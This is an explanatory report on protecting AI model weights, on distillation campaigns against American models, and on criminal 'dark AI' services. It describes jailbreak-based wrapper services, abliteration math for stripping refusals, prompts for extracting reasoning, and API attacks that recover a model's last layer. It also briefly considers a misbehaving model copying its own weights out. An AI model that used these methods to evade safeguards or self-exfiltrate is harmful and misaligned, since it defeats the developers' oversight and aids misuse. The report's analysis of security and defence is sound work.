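Nobody has shown that a leading model would still work well after such heavy compression. But even the ordinary fourfold compression that developers use themselves cuts the time needed to copy out the weights from weeks to days, so a company that bases its egress limit on the size of the full file will overestimate how long a theft would take.

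Brown and colleagues also tested three defences that alter the weights themselves. Training a model to be harder to compress made the compressed file only 3 to 10 per cent larger. Regularly rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers should prevent pieces stolen on different days from fitting together. The researchers could undo the rearrangement for a single layer with little effort, but recovering a whole model was much harder.

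They preferred the third defence, a *forensic watermark*, which is a signature hidden in the weights that records where and when a particular copy was in use. It takes a fraction of a second to add to a layer, and it survived further training, although they didn't test it against someone deliberately trying to remove it. A watermark could help a company prove that a competitor's product is a stolen copy and find out which data centre it came from. It would do little against an intelligence service, because a government that keeps the model on its own secret network never has to show it to anyone who could read the mark.

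Brown and colleagues call limits on outgoing traffic one of the most straightforward and effective defences. They also suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the systems that turn its output into images or speech. The machines holding the language model's weights would then need to send out little more than text, which would move a thief from the bottom of the table back towards the top.

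### Keeping the weights encrypted

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, and RAND expects some of it even at SL1. But when the model runs, the chips need full access to the weights to do the arithmetic, as Anthropic explains in a white paper written with the security firm Irregular. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist but aren't yet practical at this scale. An intruder on a running server can therefore find the weights unencrypted in its memory.

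*Confidential computing* is meant to close this gap. The chip sets aside a protected area of memory that neither the rest of the computer, including its operating system, nor its administrators can read. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes how this works on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. The weights reach the processor encrypted. The processor decrypts them inside the protected area only after its security components have confirmed that the hardware and software are what they should be, a step called *attestation*.

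With this in place, an intruder who controls the server no longer gets the unencrypted weights, as the compression study assumes. The forum post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* adds that the same protection covers customers' questions. This may matter commercially, because a bank or hospital will pay for privacy, but few customers will pay extra to protect a supplier's model from foreign theft.

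RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024. The people Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth in importance among the field's priorities, and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Irregular, which employs several of the people behind that ranking, says its own white paper on confidential computing goes further than RAND's brief directions.

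The hardware protection has gaps. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips it still depends partly on the server's central processor. Manufacturers also do not design it to withstand physical attacks, so it is not guaranteed to stop someone who can open the machine. It does not prevent an intruder from combining several permitted operations to steal the weights. Nor can it verify that the person who approved a program was honest, so insiders remain a threat.

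Thiergart and colleagues warn that chip security features take years to develop, and that an AI company that wants them must influence the manufacturer's plans while the chip is still being designed. *CloakLM* explores a stopgap that scrambles the layout of the model in the processor's memory, so that an intruder who copies the memory would have more trouble reassembling the model.

### Plans for SL5

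Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft standard focuses on what takes longest to prepare, mainly buildings, hardware and staff vetting.

The draft avoids the conflict with selling to the public by leaving out that part of the business. Its main example is a company whose AI does most of the research on the next AI. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a model to earn more by working inside the company than by answering customers, so the company could afford to cut it off from the internet.

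In this design, researchers work on a network with no outside connection. The network contains *weight enclaves*, each in a single building, which hold the weights and run only code that the company has tested and signed. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing bandwidth is meant to prevent theft even if every other measure fails. Anything too large for the limit has to leave on an encrypted drive.

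Companies may want to train one model across several data centres, which have to exchange huge amounts of data during training. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may be infeasible under their limit, and they mention daily deliveries of drives as one speculative workaround. They also leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough, or whether companies will need the government to do it.

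RAND is now more optimistic, at least about special cases. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 buildings for running finished models and says they can be built today with proven technology. The design relies on strict separation between systems and on *data diodes*, devices that let data through in one direction only. The proposal is largely consistent with RAND's 2024 verdict, which concerned companies that serve the public over the internet. The new buildings would have limited connections, fixed software and very few visitors, and RAND recommends them for national security and emergency services. The next step is detailed design and prototypes, so the claim that the buildings would work is untested.

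Meanwhile the industry is building ordinary data centres very quickly. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, they are not on track to withstand advanced states, and adding protection later costs more and is sometimes impossible. The report also argues that the problem is likely to persist, because some of the harm from a theft falls on competitors and national security, so companies will tend to spend too little on guarding their weights. In July 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, published a draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which covers the threats to AI data centres and the gaps in their security and makes some basic recommendations.

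### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah. Reuters couldn't verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its questions.

On RAND's definitions, such a company should stop most amateurs and opportunists, and perhaps a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee, but it shouldn't expect to stop a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency. These ratings are uncertain, though. RAND doesn't certify anyone and describes its levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Two competent assessors could disagree about the same company, and the Reuters account doesn't identify who made these assessments. The Free Press Journal's summary overstates the finding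 by placing both companies "below the required" SL3. Reuters reported "at or just below", and RAND's levels aren't a requirement.

The finding is still plausible. SL4 requires hardware that was barely available in 2024 and restrictions that would be painful for a company racing to release its next model. In *Security*, a FAR.AI talk on protecting data centres and weights, a speaker said that AI researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops. Any company where this happens fails SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers. The speaker expected the practice to be scaled back and didn't accuse OpenAI or Anthropic of it in particular.

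Public information shows that the companies are working on security, but not which security level they have reached. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has been recruiting from the CIA. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer are both listed as contributors to the SL5 draft, with a note that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Anthropic's work on confidential computing addresses one of the requirements for SL4. This is consistent with both companies taking state espionage seriously but not yet being ready for it. Outsiders can't check much more, because publishing details of the companies' defences would help attackers.

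### When both sides use AI

RAND classifies attackers by the number of skilled people and months of work they can commit, and AI can now do some of that work. If AI lets ten people do what used to take a hundred, a criminal group in the OC3 row of the table moves towards OC4, and a company that built its defences for the old OC3 becomes less safe. RAND published its scores in 2024 and warned that the feasibility of some methods might change substantially.

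The change is likely to be greatest in finding software flaws. RAND assumed that only well-resourced organisations could build up a large stock of zero-days, because finding each flaw took scarce experts a long time. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, wrote that some countries and organisations could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade", but did not allege that anyone had used them against China. Chen has political reasons to stress American capabilities, but he runs one of the services that Western companies fear most, so his view of where hacking is going deserves some weight.

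Criminals are also using AI in attacks. The operators of the tool that Symantec caught used other people's models, so they got the extra labour for free. This is evidence that AI makes attacks cheaper, but not that it can get a small group through the defences around a leading model's weights.

Several obstacles depend little on an attacker's skill with software. An AI model can write a persuasive message to an employee, but it can't walk into a guarded building. Copying two terabytes at one megabyte a second takes 23 days, however skilled the intruder is. As hacking gets easier, defences that rely on systems being hard to hack protect less, so physical limits and disconnected networks become more valuable.

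AI also adds a new kind of insider. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that AI assistants, which companies give wide access to their code and documents, could reveal restricted material to employees who aren't cleared for it. Thiergart and colleagues count a compromised or misbehaving model as an insider threat itself, since it might try to copy itself out. They expect most defences against states to help with this, but leave specific measures to a later draft.

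Defenders gain from the same tools. A company can have AI search its own code for flaws before an attacker sees the code, and fixing a flaw removes it for every attacker. Gekker and colleagues list large-scale auditing and writing more secure code among the ways AI could strengthen defence. But they warn that AI-written software can introduce new flaws, and that companies may adopt it faster than anyone can check it.

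AI developers can use their strongest models before anyone else, an advantage most defenders lack. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave a few others the same advantage. That head start doesn't reach everyone who looks after weights, a group that includes the cloud providers and hosting companies AI firms depend on. Safeguards on the models can also remove it, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its own break-in.

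Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more probably depends on the system being defended. An ordinary company network contains thousands of programs, many of them old and written by somebody else, and an attacker with AI needs a flaw in only one of them. If a weight enclave runs only a small amount of signed code, a defender with AI might be able to check all of it. AI therefore strengthens the case for the most restrictive parts of SL4 and SL5, which RAND's experts argued about most because of their cost.

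## How much of a model can be copied through its answers?

Even if a company guards its weights well, a rival can become a customer and train its own model on the original model's answers, a technique called distillation. How much of the original's ability the rival copies depends on the questions it asks, the answers it gets and how capable its own model already was.

### From questions to a trained model

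The distiller starts with a *student*, usually a pretrained model that can already write prose and code, and has it imitate a stronger model, the *teacher*, to make it better at particular things.

The distiller first needs prompts, such as maths problems or programming tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Anyone might send such a prompt once, but Anthropic says that variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Questions from real users are especially useful because they resemble the work the student model will do. According to ThePrint, Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI passed live conversations with their own customers to Claude and trained on its replies. Some of those conversations contained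 sensitive information.

The distiller then collects the answers and throws out the bad ones, for example by running code to see whether it works or comparing a solution with a known result. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, includes a small example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

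This further training is called *fine-tuning*. The student reads a prompt and the first part of the teacher's answer, and gives every possible next token a probability. The training software then adjusts the student's weights to raise the probability of the token that the teacher actually wrote. For a prompt x and an answer consisting of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it minimises

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

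where θ stands for the student's weights and p for the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token that the student considered 50 per cent likely adds 0.69 to the total, and one it considered 1 per cent likely adds 4.6, so the surprises have the most influence. Pretraining uses the same formula on ordinary text.

The teacher can also score several of the student's answers to a question, each against a list of criteria. *Reinforcement learning* then makes the student more likely to write answers like those that scored well. A score contains much less information than a full answer, but it applies to the student's own mistakes. The student might overtake the teacher at some tasks, since it is often easier to recognise a good solution than to write one. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader for this kind of training.

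### What the text leaves out

A developer that distils its own model can use more than the text. At each step the teacher computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 or more. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher might give "Canberra" 96 per cent and "Sydney" 3 per cent, with the rest spread over thousands of unlikely words. A customer sees only "Canberra". A student trained on the full list also learns that Sydney is the most tempting mistake and that "banana" is hardly a candidate. The formula then counts every token v in the vocabulary, in proportion to the teacher's probability q for it:

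L(θ) = −Σₜ Σᵥ q(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised this method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). An outsider could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly, but would need about 33 attempts on average to see "Sydney" once, and would pay for each one. A student trained on text alone therefore learns less per question, so the distiller has to ask many more.

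Chains of thought make up for some of this. If the teacher answers a maths problem with only "42", the student has one or two tokens to learn from and no indication of how to reach the answer. A 3,000-token chain of thought gives the student 3,000 tokens to learn from, including the teacher's false starts and how it recovered from them. Partly for this reason, companies that sell reasoning models usually hide the full chain of thought.

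The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* describes ways around that. (The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.) Distillers can ask the teacher for step-by-step reasoning, give it a draft chain of thought to criticise and improve, or ask it to grade an answer and explain its criteria. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished response.

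The trade-secret argument depends partly on what the NSA, CISA and FBI mean by chain-of-thought extraction. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes the tactic as asking a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it has already given, and calls this a way of extracting the hidden chain of thought. But the model responds by writing a new explanation, which may differ from the hidden text and which any customer could request. That explanation may be excellent training material without being a secret. Anthropic says that Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, which comes closer to taking something hidden, but does not say how far Moonshot got.

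### Recovering actual weights through an API

A student model can imitate a teacher model without anyone obtaining any of the teacher's weights. Recovering the weights is a different attack, and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that it was partly possible.

One attack targets the model's last layer. This layer takes a list of d numbers, produced by the earlier layers, and turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The list has perhaps a few thousand numbers and there are 100,000 scores, so every set of scores is a mixture of the same d patterns. Someone who collects more than d sets of scores can use standard linear algebra to count the patterns, which gives d, and to recover the last layer's weights, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

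APIs didn't return all the scores, but OpenAI's let customers boost chosen tokens and see the probabilities of the top few. The researchers used this to work out the remaining scores a few at a time. They recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found the hidden dimension, d, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000.

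OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. The attack exposed a trade secret, since d indicates how large a model is. But nobody can run a model from its last layer alone, and no one has publicly shown a way to recover all the weights of a leading model by asking it questions.

### The accusations of 2026

American companies have complained about DeepSeek since its R1 model drew wide attention in January 2025. R1 seemed to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1, and many reports put its training cost at roughly $6 million. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, states that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people allegedly connected to DeepSeek drawing large amounts of data from OpenAI's API in 2024.

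In a memo to the House committee on competition with China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories (Taipei Times, 2026, using Bloomberg's reporting). OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had disguised their requests by sending them through other companies' routing services.

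Anthropic published numbers eleven days later and has since added more. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* covers a letter Anthropic sent to two senators in June, and ThePrint gives the figure from Anthropic's September report.

| Anthropic's allegation | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies |
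| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | As above |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | As above |
| June 2026, for 22 April to 5 June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| September 2026, for May to July | Alibaba | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 |

The periods covered by the two Alibaba figures overlap by about five weeks, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice. The later figure averages roughly 1.6 million exchanges a day, and Anthropic put the daily peak at nearly 3 million. DeepSeek, the company politicians mention most, accounts for less than 1 per cent of the February total.

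The amount of training data these figures represent is hard to estimate. An exchange might be a one-line question or a long programming session, and Anthropic can't see which of its answers a rival used for training. Some exchanges may not be distillation at all. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese engineers who want help with their own code also have to use proxies, which mix everyone's traffic together. But Anthropic says the volume, structure and focus of the prompts were unlike normal use.

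Anthropic's evidence about who was responsible is more specific. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched data attached to Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff. It says it caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running, and saw it redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't check any of this, because only Anthropic has the logs. But OpenAI describes similar behaviour by DeepSeek, and Yusuf Mahmood said in written testimony to the same House committee that Google and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

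### The joint advisory

The American government adopted these complaints in stages. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable, as TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports. In their joint advisory of 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies and listed the models each had allegedly used. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has the fullest account.

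| Company | American models it allegedly distilled | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | R1 and V3: reasoning, legal work, using software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Many, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Kimi K2 and K3: coding, maths, reinforcement learning |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Qwen: customer service and multi-step tasks |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | M2: reasoning and reinforcement learning |
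| StepFun | Claude and versions of GPT-5 | Step 4: coding and multi-step tasks |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

MiniMax allegedly tried to persuade Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. StepFun allegedly pooled its employees' subscriptions and spread requests evenly among them. The agencies also describe transfer stations and automatic systems that switched routes whenever a provider blocked one.

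The advisory is better evidence than a company's blog post because three agencies signed it, but it isn't wholly independent of the companies. SecureWorld notes that the agencies rely on industry disclosures for the size of the proxy networks, and the story of MiniMax's 24-hour switch also appears in Anthropic's February post. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), is consistent with one of the newest claims. It states that a single case of illicit distillation involved the company's Fable or Mythos class of models, which includes Fable 5.

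The agencies claim only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld points out that the advisory presents no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated them. Awareness is a weak claim by now, because the Chinese government has known of the accusations since at least July 2026, when American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, according to the Reuters review. Whether it knew in late 2024 matters more, but nobody has published evidence on that. Chinese policy documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but they contain no instruction to distil American models.

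None of the six accused companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web, and an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed it as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. The embassy had called the White House's April accusation "pure slander", as PC Gamer reported. DeepSeek's researchers addressed an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published their paper on R1. They told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They added that the underlying model had trained on web pages, which by then contained plenty of AI-generated text. A model can therefore pick up some of ChatGPT's habits without anyone at the company sending ChatGPT a question, so similarity between two models is weak evidence that one was copied from the other.

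### How much does distillation explain?

The agencies' strongest claim, quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this, calling distillation one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

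In April, the White House made the more modest claim that the copies appear to perform comparably on selected benchmarks, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. This implies that they may not match the original elsewhere. Reuters likewise states that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

Experiments support that concession. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the fine-tuned models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But direct tests of knowledge and skill showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks their training examples didn't cover. They copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised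 style but still got facts wrong. Starting from a stronger base model helped much more than adding imitation data.

That result predates reasoning models, and training on chains of thought seems to transfer more ability. When DeepSeek released R1, it also fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples generated with R1. One of these, based on Alibaba's 32-billion-weight Qwen model, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1 itself. When DeepSeek instead gave the same base model extensive reinforcement learning without R1's examples, it solved only 47 per cent. So a good model trained on a stronger model's full reasoning can come close to the stronger model on the kind of problem it practised. However, DeepSeek had R1's complete chains of thought, and someone distilling Claude or GPT usually doesn't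 have those models' complete chains of thought.

These results also give some idea of what the alleged volumes could achieve. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about sixteen times as many as the examples in DeepSeek's experiment. The 150,000 that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are less than a fifth as many, though the researchers in Shanghai thought 10,750 examples worth training on. Such quantities could plausibly improve a model's coding or reasoning. They couldn't replace pretraining. DeepSeek reports training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion tokens of Claude's answers would be less than a tenth of 1 per cent of that. (The share understates their value, because a small amount of good material late in training can change a model's behaviour a great deal.)

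The advisory's case against DeepSeek also has a problem with dates, because many of the models that SecureWorld lists as DeepSeek's targets came out after the releases that made DeepSeek famous, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. These later models are Claude 3.7 and its successors, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Of the models listed, only the versions of GPT-4 could have contributed to the original V3 and R1. The newer ones could have helped with the updates that DeepSeek later published under the same names, so the list may well be accurate.

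The agencies call the well-known figure of $5.6 million for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. It does omit that cost, but DeepSeek's technical report presents the figure only as the price of renting chips for the training run, and expressly excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure therefore doesn't give the full cost of developing the model, whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything, and it can't show how much distillation saved.

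Anthropic has a stake in how people answer this question. It supports American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and argues that observers wrongly take fast Chinese progress as proof that the restrictions have failed. The policy looks better if the progress came from distillation. Smuggling is another possible explanation that doesn't depend on Chinese ingenuity. Just Security reports a senior American official's claim that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. If the claim is true, the chips account for some of the progress that the advisory attributes to distillation.

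Just Security favours sanctions but accepts that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given campaign improved a model. A proper test would require training the same model with and without the American models' answers, which only the accused companies could do. Distillation probably gave several Chinese models a substantial part of their skill at coding and multi-step tasks, where the alleged campaigns concentrated, and probably helped their developers follow each new American release more quickly. The word "core" goes further than the public evidence supports, and even a company that relied heavily on distillation would have needed a strong model of its own to train on the answers.

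### Do the safeguards come along?

Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. They certainly lack its filters and account monitoring, which stay on the developer's servers. Refusals may carry over, because they are text like any other output, and a student model trained on enough of them will learn to refuse.

Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models produced less toxic text than the models they started from, apparently because they had picked up ChatGPT's politeness along with its style. But the researchers had trained them on a broad collection of ChatGPT's conversations. Someone who asks only about code and mathematics will seldom get a refusal, and will probably delete any that turn up, because a refusal doesn't show how to solve the problem.

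Distillation may also weaken the student model's existing refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that further training on ordinary, harmless examples could do this even when nobody intended it. A company that distils Claude's coding skills could therefore end up with a model that is both more capable and easier to misuse than the one it started with.

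*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that some traits can pass from a teacher model to a student through unrelated data. A model that had been made to prefer owls produced lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. Caution might pass unnoticed in the same way, through answers that have nothing to do with safety. But the effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, so if a Chinese company trains its own model on Claude's answers, neither the company nor Anthropic can count on Claude's caution being passed on this way.

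Distillers can also choose to copy political behaviour. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects. Whether a distilled model is safe depends mostly on what its new developer wants from it. Anthropic's prediction is reasonable for a developer that doesn't care about misuse, but it would be wrong about one that adds good safeguards.

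### The accusers' own training data

Many people have little sympathy for these complaints because the companies making them trained on other people's writing without asking. When Anthropic published its February accusations, Fortune (2026) noted that the company had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over their books. Music publishers are also suing Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs, alleging that it copied lyrics to train Claude. Anthropic says this was fair use.

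The objection is a good point about fairness, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns happened. Anthropic's defenders can reply that reading public web pages differs from opening thousands of accounts under false pretences, but the authors' case was about books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic got into trouble over how it obtained the books, much as the distillers' legal risk comes mainly from how they gained access to the model.

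American officials have been careful on this point in formal statements. In the passages quoted in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, the agencies accuse the companies of violating terms of use. At the Chengdu meetings, American officials warned that some of the activity "could" amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side said it was open to acting where theft had occurred, but made no commitments. According to one of Reuters' sources, Chinese developers have since asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

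According to Just Security, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies recommended in May 2025 that Congress make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms of service. His recommendation suggests that existing laws do not clearly make distillation theft.

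## What do underground markets sell as criminal AI?

Distilling a model takes engineers, computing power and a capable model to start from. Criminals who have none of these can buy a *dark AI service*, a chatbot or tool that its seller advertises as free of safeguards. The best known is WormGPT, which went on sale on the message board Hack Forums in 2023, marketed as an unrestricted alternative to ChatGPT. *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) lists others, including FraudGPT, DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and GhostGPT.

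Buying a criminal AI service is much like buying ordinary software. *Malla* (2024), the first systematic study of these services, describes customers who find a listing, follow it to a storefront, pay, and get a chat window or an API. They mostly want malicious code, phishing emails or scam web pages.

Some sellers offer AI output instead of access to a chatbot. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, quote one who in 2023 offered fake nude pictures of any woman the customer chose, at $1 each or $75 for 90. They suggest tracking such prices to measure how well safeguards work. Presumably nobody would pay for these pictures if a mainstream app made them for free.

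### Behind the advertisement

Many dark AI services are *wrappers* around somebody else's model. The seller opens an account with an AI company, or uses a stolen one, and writes a jailbreak. The service adds the jailbreak to each customer's message, sends both to the closed model and passes back the answer. The seller doesn't need special hardware or knowledge of how to train a model. But if the AI company closes the account or blocks the jailbreak, the service stops working until the seller finds a replacement.

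*Malla* examined 212 services in 2023 and found only eight models behind them. It tested some of the services on writing malicious code, phishing emails and phishing websites, and found that those services could produce basic code for exploiting software flaws. Models and safeguards have since changed too much for these tests to show what such services can do now.

Sellers have continued to relabel other people's models. In June 2025 the security firm Cato Networks reported that two newer services using the WormGPT name ran on xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral. In February 2026 Google's Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox, which its seller advertised as a custom-built, privately hosted AI for hackers, ran on several commercial and third-party products, including Google's Gemini.

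Other sellers run an uncensored open-weight model on machines they own or rent. Ryu and colleagues note that these services tend to be more expensive but more reliable, since no AI company can cut them off. The model may be weak, though. WormGPT's seller claimed to use GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights that is older and much weaker than ChatGPT.

In 2024, some forum users who said they had built a much-publicised criminal chatbot, which they had since withdrawn, complained that the press had made them look far more dangerous than they were. They admitted that the chatbot was just an unrestricted ChatGPT, named GPT-J-6B as their model, and said that anyone could do as well or better by jailbreaking the real ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues reproduce the post, reworded like all their quotations to protect the writers.

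*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 52 websites that ran on uncensored open models, 37 of which also offered closed models or open ones with their safeguards intact. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play site, had renamed two free models "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)", so that customers paying $19.99 to $99.99 a month couldn't easily tell what they were. Nearly half of the 52 sites used at least one model whose licence restricts commercial use, so publishers of open models can also have their terms broken.

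Some sellers take buyers' money and deliver nothing, and the buyers can hardly go to the police. Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in obvious scams in the first half of 2026, usually by people pretending to resell access to Claude.

Even a service that works is risky for the customer, because its operator can read every request. Ryu and colleagues point out that the operator could also plant security holes in the code the chatbot writes. To test whether people would notice such holes, they tampered with ChatGPT accounts and web browsers rather than setting up a criminal chatbot. Of 21 participants with experience in programming and security, 17 missed the holes. A novice who buys a hacking tool because they can't write one would probably do no better.

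### Removing the refusals

Sellers can find ready-made uncensored open models, and making new ones has become easy. The older method is to fine-tune a model on deliberately toxic examples, or on examples with every refusal removed. Lin and colleagues found scripts that remove refusals automatically by searching for 227 stock phrases, such as "As an AI language model, I cannot".

The newer method, *abliteration*, needs no further training. As a model processes a prompt, each layer passes a long list of numbers, x, to the next. Researchers discovered that when a model is about to refuse, these lists tend to shift in one particular direction. Software can estimate that direction by comparing the lists for prompts the model refuses with those for prompts it answers. If r is the direction, scaled to length one, then x · r measures how far a list has shifted towards refusal, and the software removes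 the shift:

x′ = x − (x · r)r

The same subtraction can also be applied to the weights, so that the model can no longer produce the shift. Everything else stays roughly the same, so abliteration doesn't teach the model anything, and a model that was bad at writing malware before will still be bad at it.

Abliteration also doesn't work perfectly. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful prompts to twelve abliterated models and their originals. The originals answered 12.5 per cent of the prompts without using a refusal phrase, and the abliterated versions answered 68 per cent. The second figure may be a little low, because an answer that opened with a disclaimer and then complied would have counted as a refusal.

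A free program called Heretic automatically removes a model's refusals. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that the user types two lines of instructions and may wait only a few minutes. Journalists at the Financial Times used it to strip the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, according to The Insider's *FT*, a Russian summary of the newspaper's investigation. The altered model then answered a question the original had refused, about the lethal dose of ricin. Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, said he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

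Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told WXXI News that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do this, but that can only be true of small models. Llama 3.3's 70 billion weights take up 35 gigabytes even at half a byte each, far more memory than a $400 laptop has.

### Thousands of free models

Hugging Face hosts the results, and published counts vary widely because they count different things:

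| When | Models on Hugging Face | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 11,598 | Everything that Lin and colleagues classed as uncensored, including compressed copies |
| July 2025 | 548 | The part of that total whose developers described abliterating the model |
| May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News |
| July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" |
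| Later in 2026 | Over 8,000 | Search results for "abliterated", according to CBS News |

The July 2026 figure comes from *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Lin and colleagues' total from a year earlier is higher only because they used a much broader definition. They couldn't test each of hundreds of thousands of models, so they trained software to infer whether a model was uncensored from its description, its training data and the models it came from. If somebody had fine-tuned an uncensored model on toxic data, for example, the result was probably uncensored too. They then tested 84 of the models their software had flagged and judged all of them uncensored.

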